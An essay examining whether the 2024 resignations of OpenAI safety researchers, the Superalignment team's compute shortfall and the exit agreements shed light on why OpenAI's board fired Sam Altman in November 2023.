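# OpenAI's 2024 Safety Departures as Evidence About Why Its Board Fired Sam Altman in 2023

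## The 2023 firing and the reasons given at the time

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason it gave publicly was that he had not been candid with the board. Almost all of the staff threatened to quit. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Over the following year OpenAI lost much of its staff working on the long-term dangers of AI, and many commentators then concluded that the firing had been a fight about safety that the safety side lost. Judging that view requires knowing what the directors' job was and what they and the people around them said in November 2023.

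### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology they hoped to build. By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake.

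OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that directors normally owe to a company or its owners) is to humanity. The mission explicitly includes safety. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about a late race to AGI with no time for precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious rival got close first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. In its tax forms for 2022, which The Fletcher School has compared with later ones, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The subsidiary's operating agreement also put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the clause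 under which duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

So a director in 2023 had no obligation to maximise the company's value, and could slow it down as part of the job. VentureBeat reported shortly before the firing that the directors would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The licences held by Microsoft, the company's largest investor, would not cover a system that met the definition.

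The board had six members by then. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (a cofounder and the chief scientist) worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) did not work there and held no equity in it. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo formed the majority of four that removed Altman.

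Toner and McCauley left the board that month as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever also lost his seat, though he stayed at the company until the following May. D'Angelo kept his seat, and OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the arrangement in force since October 2025, still lists him as a director.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the firing, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, took charge of a new group, the Superalignment team. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual technique had human judges compare a model's answers, then trained the model towards the ones they preferred. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this would fail for a system much smarter than its judges, because people cannot reliably supervise work they cannot follow.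 They thought such a system might arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and they admitted that nobody had a way of controlling one. They gave themselves four years to build an automated researcher about as good as a human, check it, partly by training deliberately misaligned models and seeing whether their tests caught them, and then run it on the problem at enormous scale.

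The company backed the plan with a promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means processing power. The pledge covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluded anything it bought later, and came with no schedule. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that computing power. It is less clear how much of the shortfall anyone could have seen in November 2023, when the pledge was four months into its four years.

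### Five days in November

The board announced the firing on the Friday in a short statement (OpenAI, 2023). It said that "a deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which kept the directors from doing their job. The board gave no examples, though Sutskever had put some in a memo to his fellow directors that became public only much later. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman quit within hours.

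At an all-hands meeting soon afterwards, Sutskever told staff that the board had to act "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". According to Platformer, some employees took this to mean that OpenAI had been moving too fast. They may have been right, but his words closely restate OpenAI's mission, which is broad enough to cover almost any reason for firing a chief executive, including lying.

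On Sunday, after a weekend of talks about Altman's return had failed, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), had a copy with signatures from a majority of the staff but could not confirm that all the signatories were employees. The letter also alleged that when executives urged the board to step down, the board replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This is only one side's account, but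 a director could seriously have held that position under the Charter.

Sutskever also signed the letter, Mobile World Live reported, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He did not say whether he now thought the board's reasons were bad or only the consequences.

That left three directors holding out, and they settled late on Tuesday. Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars* credits Shear with negotiating Altman's return. Shear had held the post for about three days, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI dates the decision to rehire Altman to 21 November, while most accounts put his reinstatement on the 22nd. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Altman did not get his seat back at first, and the new directors promised to commission an independent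 review of what had happened. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort in reaching a solution and wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will.

### The denials and the law firm's review

Two people had by then said that safety was not the reason. On the Saturday after the firing, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not made in response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial ...", and blamed a breakdown in communication. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) includes the full memo. Early on Monday, Shear (2023) posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that".

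Neither man had been a director when the board voted. Both had talked to people who were, which counts for something, but they also had a company to hold together. Lightcap was writing to bewildered colleagues the morning after, and promised them in the same memo that the executives were pushing for a resolution. Shear added that he was not "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising its models, which is the sort of thing one tells nervous customers. Some readers seized on his word "specific", since a general disagreement about safety would slip past it. I do not think much hangs on the adjective

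In a later interview, Shear went further, saying he had seen no evidence that Altman and the board disagreed about timelines or danger.

The fullest official account came in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers, sitting as a special committee of the new board, had hired the firm, which conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman. It found that the decision did not stem from "concerns regarding product safety or security, the pace of development", or from concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately,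 but that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. They had the discretion to fire him, the firm found, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The firm ruled out concerns about both product safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing. "Product safety" alone could mean harm from things like ChatGPT and leave out the longer-range fear of AI that escapes human control. But going too fast is exactly the danger that the Charter's writers had in mind, so it is hard to read the firm's wording as leaving out that fear.

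The summary is less convincing because OpenAI released little else and never published a full report. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust. If Altman had misled the directors about safety, a lawyer could fairly describe that as a breakdown in trust, even though the board was worried about safety. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, so they had little reason to press the point. None of this makes the finding false. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust". A new chairman determined to clear Altman would be unlikely to have said that the board that fired him acted in good faith.

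### Three readings

Within days of the firing people were explaining it in three ways, which the rest of the argument keeps coming back to.

The press at first favoured the safety reading, in which disagreement over AI safety was a main reason for the firing. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, quotes Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who called the firing "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", one keen on rapid commercial growth and the other afraid that AI threatened humanity's existence. She also cites a New York Times report that Sutskever was growing alarmed and thought Altman was not attentive enough to the risks. Platformer added that OpenAI's launch of customised chatbots, a step towards software that acts on its own, had reportedly infuriated Sutskever less than two weeks before the vote. There were also reports of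 a staff letter to the board about a research breakthrough. The outside directors' connections made this explanation seem more plausible. VentureBeat had described all three as tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funded much early work on AI risk, although an OpenAI spokesperson denied that any of them was an effective altruist.

The candour reading accepts the board's own explanation, that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them. The board's statement of 17 November supports this reading, as does the later WilmerHale summary. Its weakness in those months was that nobody on the board would say what he had not been candid about.

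One interpretation is that the firing was a struggle over control and personal standing. In a note on the New York Times report *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison wrote that it was the first reporting to offer even a glimmer of an explanation. According to the report, the directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, notably over who should replace departed members, and this dispute had left the board with only six people. The report also said that in 2021 a senior scientist and other researchers tried to get the board to push Altman out, failed, and left to found the rival Anthropic.

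These readings are compatible. Hao and Warzel's sentence is about both power and safety. A director might have wanted Altman supervised for safety reasons, found that the board could not supervise him because he was not candid with it, and then realized that the dispute over new directors was about to decide who would supervise him. The four directors may also have had different reasons. The readings differ on which consideration was decisive, meaning that without it the vote would have gone the other way.

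The explanation that the board fired Altman over safety dominated the headlines in the first weekend, and it never quite went away. But after the denials and the WilmerHale summary, the prevailing explanation was that he had not been candid with the board, though the public did not know why trust had broken down. That was still the accepted account in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team they had led.

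## What the departing staff said about their reasons

The people who left in 2024 had worked on keeping future AI systems under control or on related policy questions, and most of them left quietly. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight in the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) had listed eight more by late August, and two well-known people left in the autumn.

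| Name | Role at OpenAI | Date in 2024 | How they left | Reason given in public | Mentions the 2023 firing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | Resigned | None at the time ("no comment") | No |
| Ryan Lowe | Alignment researcher | March | Left | None | No |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak; he blames a security memo he sent to the board | In passing |
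| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning researcher, earlier on safety | April | Dismissed | OpenAI alleged a leak; no known account from him | No known account |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Resigned | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI | Not in April; yes in August |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy researcher | April | Left | None; moved to a legal research institute | No |
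| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment | 14 May | Resigned | A personally meaningful project | No |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-lead of Superalignment | Mid-May | Resigned | Disagreement with the leadership over priorities | No |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Researchers | By August | Left | Goldman quotes none of them | Goldman quotes none of them |
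| John Schulman | Cofounder, in charge of alignment after Leike | August | Resigned | To concentrate on alignment research, at Anthropic | No |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Resigned | Independence and freedom to publish | Not as a reason |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | November | Resigned | Ready for something new after almost seven years | No |

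Only Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. The others could know the board's reasons only second-hand, if they knew them at all.

Brundage was an early signatory of the November 2023 staff letter, but according to Transformer, Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed it. Nearly all their colleagues did, so not signing took some courage. It did not necessarily mean they backed the board, however, since Leike publicly called on the directors to resign.

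### Quiet exits and two dismissals

Saunders, the first to go, announced his resignation in February on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He described some of the work he had done but gave no reason for leaving. In August, he and Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, the Californian state senator behind an AI safety bill called SB 1047, that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". He had become much less guarded mostly for contractual reasons, which are explained below.

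Lowe and O'Keefe did not complain publicly when they left. During the arguments in May, Lowe said only that he was grateful to have worked with Leike.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April on an accusation of leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information broke the story, citing one person with knowledge of it, but could not establish what information the two were accused of leaking. They also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, which encouraged readers to connect the dismissals with the failed firing of Altman. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds, also citing The Information, that OpenAI had carried out an internal investigation first.

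Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview in June. He had written a memo about the company's security and shared it with members of the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that the leadership was "very unhappy" about this, that "the board hassled leadership about security", and that human resources gave him an official warning. The immediate trigger for his dismissal several months later was a different document, on preparedness, safety and security, which he had shared with some outside researchers. He said that sharing it was normal practice at the time, and that the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier memo. He also said that shortly before he was fired, a lawyer asked him what he had been doing during the board's attempt to remove Altman.

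An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that July that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his leaving. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a real complaint about a leak and punish it more harshly because it is already annoyed with the employee. If his account is accurate, staff, directors and executives were already quarrelling over security some months before April 2024. But he gives the timing only as "several months", so it is unclear whether the directors who read his memo were the ones who fired Altman. The dispute was also about theft of the company's secrets, a narrower worry than losing control of AI.

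Kokotajlo gave the first full explanation. He wrote that he had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". An insider whom Vox did not name also described slowly losing belief that the company meant what it promised. These complaints are about both safety and honesty, because someone who thinks AGI is dangerous has unusual reason to care whether the person building it keeps his word.

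In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns about the culture had started before the 2023 firing and that he had already begun to think of leaving. Altman's return, and the removal of directors Kokotajlo regarded as focused on safety, then "sealed the deal". Nobody else in the table has given the firing as part of their reason for leaving. Kokotajlo also said that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes, so his account is good evidence that some safety staff were uneasy before November 2023, but not of what the directors were thinking.

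### Leike's thread

Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, announcing it in two words, "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). On Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at work, he explained why in a series of posts on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted a phrase from the posts in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, and that phrase has since come to represent the whole thread. His claims cover different periods, so they are worth considering separately.

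Jan Leike joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to research how to control systems smarter than people, but he had been disagreeing with the leadership about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attacks, confidentiality and effects on society as well as alignment. Much of his disagreement was therefore about models that OpenAI expected to release fairly soon.

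"For quite some time" gives no starting date. It could just about describe the six months since the firing, but from someone who had been at OpenAI for about three years, it more naturally means longer. The period probably began before November 2023.

Leike next raised computing power. He said that "over the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for compute, and that the research had become harder and harder to do. He said this in mid-May 2024, so the period he described went back to the winter, after Altman's return. Leike did not mention the promised 20 per cent or accuse anyone of breaking a promise, though other people made that accusation.

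Towards the end, Leike wrote that "over the past years, safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ..." Of his claims, this one most clearly covers the time before the firing, since "years" must include 2023 and probably 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is good evidence that the head of alignment thought the company was neglecting safety while the old board was still in charge. He wrote it after a bad half-year, which may have affected his memory of the earlier ones, but he was well placed to know.

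Leike did not mention Altman, the board or the firing in the thread. He also did not identify a particular product or decision, or say that anyone had lied to him. He ended by telling his former colleagues he believed they could "ship" the needed culture change, which suggests he had not given up on the company. The thread establishes a long disagreement over safety between one executive and the people he reported to. Leike did not address whether any director shared his view in November or voted because of it.

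### The missing computing power

Four days after the thread, Kahn (2024) explained in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* how the team had ended up with too little computing power. OpenAI reassessed its allocation every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally, between reviews. Kahn's sources said the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

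One source said nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth every year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That share fits the first three years of the least generous reading of the pledge that Kahn's source had described, so one could argue, at a stretch, that OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But the company then dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left. If the magazine measured the share against the company's later, larger stock of computing power, it would be higher by the terms of the pledge, but that stock would have had to grow tenfold to turn 2 per cent into 20.

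When the shortage began matters more for explaining the 2023 firing. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after the confrontation between Altman and the board. One disagreed, saying they had plagued the team from the start. If the dissenter is right, Sutskever knew about them when he voted, though no other director would have had the same first-hand view. On the majority's account, the failed firing helped cause the shortage. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. He stopped coming to work after Altman returned, and Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely.

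Kahn's six sources all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity. Their accounts are still fairly convincing because they agree on the main fact, though they differ over its timing, and The New Yorker's much later figure supports them. The team did still publish some research. In December 2023 it released experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. One source said the lack of computing power had stopped the team's more ambitious ideas.

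### The end of the team

On the day of Leike's thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". It moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Schulman, a cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated group.

There is a respectable case for OpenAI's safety reorganization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, describes the alternative as keeping safety researchers apart from the people building the models. A separate team can do excellent work that nobody else uses. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. According to Kokotajlo, some of the researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But integration needs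 people who can insist on safety work, and the two most senior people who might have done so had just resigned.

Altman first responded that Leike was right, that "we have a lot more to do", and that the company was committed to doing it. The next day, in a longer joint statement, he and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's calls for international governance of AGI, the work done to release GPT-4 safely, and the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. They said they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this caused delays. They also wrote of "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing", which Kahn took to mean more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about later ones.

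That view conflicts with the premise of the Superalignment programme, which was that somebody had to solve the alignment problem before the dangerous models existed. Thoughtful people can hold either view. Altman and Brockman did not say whether the team had received its 20 per cent share of computing power, or would receive it.

### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever is the most important person for explaining the firing through the 2024 departures, but his stated reasons for leaving were the least helpful. On 14 May he wrote that the company's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous", and that he was confident it would "build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Hetzner took this to suggest that safety was not his reason for leaving.

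The message is weak evidence about whether the board fired Altman over safety. Taken literally, it counts against that explanation, because the one departing employee who had voted to fire Altman said he trusted Altman's company to build AGI safely. But few people take farewell messages literally, and he had reasons to be polite. He had publicly regretted the firing, had just spent six months away from his desk, and may have been subject to the exit agreements described below. He might have written the same message whether he still thought Altman was a danger or had simply moved on.

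In June Sutskever announced the project, a company called Safe Superintelligence that he had founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The announcement could be read as the explanation he had left out of the farewell, since he clearly thought that product cycles and safety research got in each other's way, and OpenAI was the obvious example.

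Sutskever had already shown how much he cared about controlling superintelligence by launching the Superalignment team, so his new company adds little evidence of that. Its founders also said they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so founding it was hardly a protest against speed. Chief scientists often want to run their own laboratories, particularly after losing a boardroom fight. Founding the company fits the view that Sutskever voted against Altman over safety about as well as it fits the view that he could no longer work with Altman.

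### The exit agreements

Many of the silences and polite statements in the table have a more mundane explanation. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units, a kind of equity that holders could sell only when the company arranged a sale. Few employees thought about a term in the papers they signed on joining, which gave anyone who left sixty days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel their units, including vested ones, which they had already fully earned.

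In a general release, two sides usually give up claims against each other. OpenAI's version went well beyond that. Its terms included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even with criticism based on public information, and a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose what was often most of their savings. Separately, the company could bar former staff from the sales that let them turn their units into money.

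The arrangement came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms on 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. One person close to the company told her they knew of nobody who had refused before Kokotajlo. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed".

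The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents. Gizmodo summarised them as evidence that Altman did know, since he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed incorporation documents, which a chief executive may well sign without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that no executive knew, because Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed exit agreements of this kind. Piper found one dated 29 April 2024, after OpenAI says it had noticed the problem.

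On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Senior people with good lawyers tend to negotiate mutual clauses, so the exception may have covered some of the best-informed witnesses.

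Saunders's "no comment" in February is weak evidence, because someone under such an agreement would be as likely to say it as someone with nothing to say. The same is true of Sutskever's kind words in May. Leike's criticism is stronger evidence because he made it six days before OpenAI released former staff from these agreements, when speaking out still looked expensive.

Staff who said little, however, were not necessarily holding back an accusation. People leave jobs for dull reasons, and the release let them say more if they wanted to, as some did. In June, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from current and former employees asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article about the letter was that some employees believed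 Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories said that agreements with the company still kept them from saying more. That is plausible, because ordinary confidentiality obligations outlast a ban on disparagement, but it also means the public has never heard details that might have settled the matter.

### The later leavers

Those who left after May 2024 did so under milder terms and were, if anything, more polite. Schulman went to Anthropic in August, writing that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said explicitly that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

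Two people in charge of alignment left within three months of each other and gave nearly opposite accounts of the leadership. Leike had fought over computing power and lost. Schulman, a cofounder, had spent much less time in that job and may have had an easier relationship with Altman. He was also joining a direct competitor, which gave him some incentive to leave on good terms. His statement is still evidence against the idea that everyone who cared about alignment had found OpenAI's leaders indifferent to it.

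Brundage's reasons are harder to classify. He left in October after six years, having advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He said he left because he wanted to be independent and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the policy. OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its members elsewhere, and offered to support his new work. He praised the company's growing investment in safety culture, and told colleagues that the consequences of speaking up were usually less serious than people assumed.

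His only explicit complaint was about publishing, though those lines can be read as frustrated, and some commentators have read them that way. Weng, who left in November, made no complaint and wrote that after almost seven years she was ready to reset and explore something new.

### How many left

The most often quoted figure came from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that nearly half had left within months, leaving only about 16. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. He thought people were individually giving up.

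Kokotajlo's estimate was an informed guess. He had left in April and still had friends inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but did not give a different number. Kokotajlo's arithmetic implies about 14 departures, yet the two lists that Transformer and Goldman had published by then contain 16 names between them, so at least some of those people must fall outside his thirty. His starting number is also imprecise. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, after several had already left, and others, such as Kokotajlo, had worked on safety elsewhere in the company.

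A careful count might well come out close to "nearly half", but the figure is too rough to support precise conclusions. Kokotajlo also could not say why everyone had left. He suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, and he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks.

In December 2023, weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI announced grants for outside research on superalignment, and the announcement named its contributors. Transformer counted ten, excluding administrative and communications staff. Three of them, Aleksander Madry, Nat McAleese and Collin Burns, still worked at OpenAI in mid-May 2024. OpenAI moved Madry out of his senior safety role in July, and Burns had left by late August.

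## How commentators reread the firing

The idea that the board fired Altman over safety predates the departures. On 20 November 2023 Fortune (2023) repeated a Bloomberg report that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce harm to the public. By the following spring most people had accepted the board's own explanation. But in the second half of May 2024, several writers reinterpreted the firing because they thought the resignations were new evidence.

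Commentators did not always say what the 2024 departures were evidence of. A writer might mean that events had proved the board right to worry about OpenAI, that the directors fired Altman because they were worried about safety, or that people left because the firing failed.

OpenAI's board said it fired Altman in November 2023 because he was not consistently candid with it, and the company reinstated him days later under pressure from employees and investors. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on the safety of future superintelligent AI, resigned. Their resignations may well show that OpenAI neglected safety, and the two may have left because the board lost its fight with Altman. But this doesn't show that the board fired him over safety.

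### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the fullest case in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), which Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, published on 22 May. He allowed that in November one could perhaps have read the affair as "pure corporate politics", with directors bristling at the power of a charismatic founder. The departures, he wrote, "make that narrative harder to believe". His reasoning runs roughly like this:

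1. Researchers who took AI risk seriously had strong reasons to stay at OpenAI. It led the race to AGI, it had the best systems to study, and it was a good place from which to sound the alarm.
2. Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe left anyway.
3. The only thing that could make such people leave was a clear sign that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work.
4. The directors who fired Altman had also cited a lack of trust, in their case that he would candidly share "safety-relevant information".
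5. So the firing and the departures belong to the same conflict.

Salib makes the last step indirectly, by listing "the ousted board members" alongside the four leavers as signs of a single shift against safety.

Salib is mostly right about the reasons to stay, and he could have added that the exit agreements, which Vox had exposed five days before his essay appeared, made leaving expensive. But OpenAI's resources were a reason to stay only for people who could use them. Leike's team had been struggling to get computing power, and Sutskever had not been at his desk for six months. Leike joined Anthropic on 28 May, six days after the essay (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Salib had called OpenAI "arguably the best place in the world to work" for researchers like Leike, but leaving was a smaller sacrifice than that implies for someone who could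 go to Anthropic.

Of the four people who left, only Leike and Kokotajlo had publicly blamed the company's attitude to safety. O'Keefe had given no reason, and Sutskever had said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Salib instead infers why they left from what they believed about AI risk, but he ignores the people who held similar beliefs and stayed. A day later Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety, though she wondered whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to say so.

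The weakest premise is that only OpenAI's abandonment of safety research could explain the departures. People also leave because they lost an argument about priorities, because the colleague who protected their budget left, or because they want to run their own lab. Leike's complaints fit a company that gave safety research too few resources at least as well as one that had given up on it.

Salib did consider some alternatives. OpenAI might have solved the problem, or learned that its systems would never be dangerous, in which case it was sensibly closing an obsolete team whose leaders were trying to stay relevant. He gave a good answer to this, which was that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, even at OpenAI. He then asked whether people inside the company might reasonably have come to disagree about how risky AGI was, but replied only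 that disbanding the team ten months after launching it would still be "wildly irresponsible". He may be right, but the company could still have disbanded the team because of such a disagreement. In the next paragraph he wrote that there were "just two possibilities", that either the departures and the loss of the directors signalled "a seismic shift" against safety, or "all of those people are delusional". He gave no grounds for excluding reasonable disagreement, or the possibility that four people left for different reasons.

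Salib's description of the board's complaint also goes beyond the statement of 17 November, which did not mention safety. He could reply that these directors were responsible for safe AGI, so anything Altman hid from them was relevant to it. But then his description would also cover a lie about money, and we could not learn from it what worried them.

Oddly, Salib left out the best link between the firing and the departures. He attributed the attempt to remove Altman to the "independent" directors, but one of the four votes came from Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI and was later first on Salib's list of people who left. An argument that began with Sutskever would have been narrower and stronger, because one could ask whether his motive for the vote in November 2023 was also his reason for leaving in May 2024.

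Taken literally, "harder to believe" is a modest claim. Salib is comparing the departures with one rival story, that the firing was purely about power, and that story could be false even if safety played only a small part. He doesn't dispute the candour reading, and his argument depends on it, since the directors' loss of trust is one of his premises.

### Other writers that May and June

Few others went as far as Salib. In the week of the resignations, Sigal Samuel of Vox published *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*. She discussed a joke then circulating on social media, "What did Ilya see?", which suggested that Sutskever had fled after seeing some terrifying system. Samuel thought the real explanation was probably Altman. Sources familiar with the company told her that safety-minded employees had lost faith in him, and one described "trust collapsing bit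 by bit". She began her account with the failed firing and counted at least five other exits since November 2023.

The directors had said much the same about Altman, and they and the staff may well have been reacting to the same behaviour. But the directors had made their complaint public in November, and some employees may have begun to doubt Altman because of it. To that extent, the staff's loss of trust would not be independent support for the board's.

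Kelsey Piper, whose reporting for Vox exposed the exit agreements, had seen the prominence of Sutskever and Leike as the strongest sign that OpenAI was committed to its mission. She concluded from the agreements that OpenAI could not have cared very deeply about outside oversight. Because her conclusion is about the company's character, it supports the view that the board was right to fire Altman but doesn't show why the board did so.

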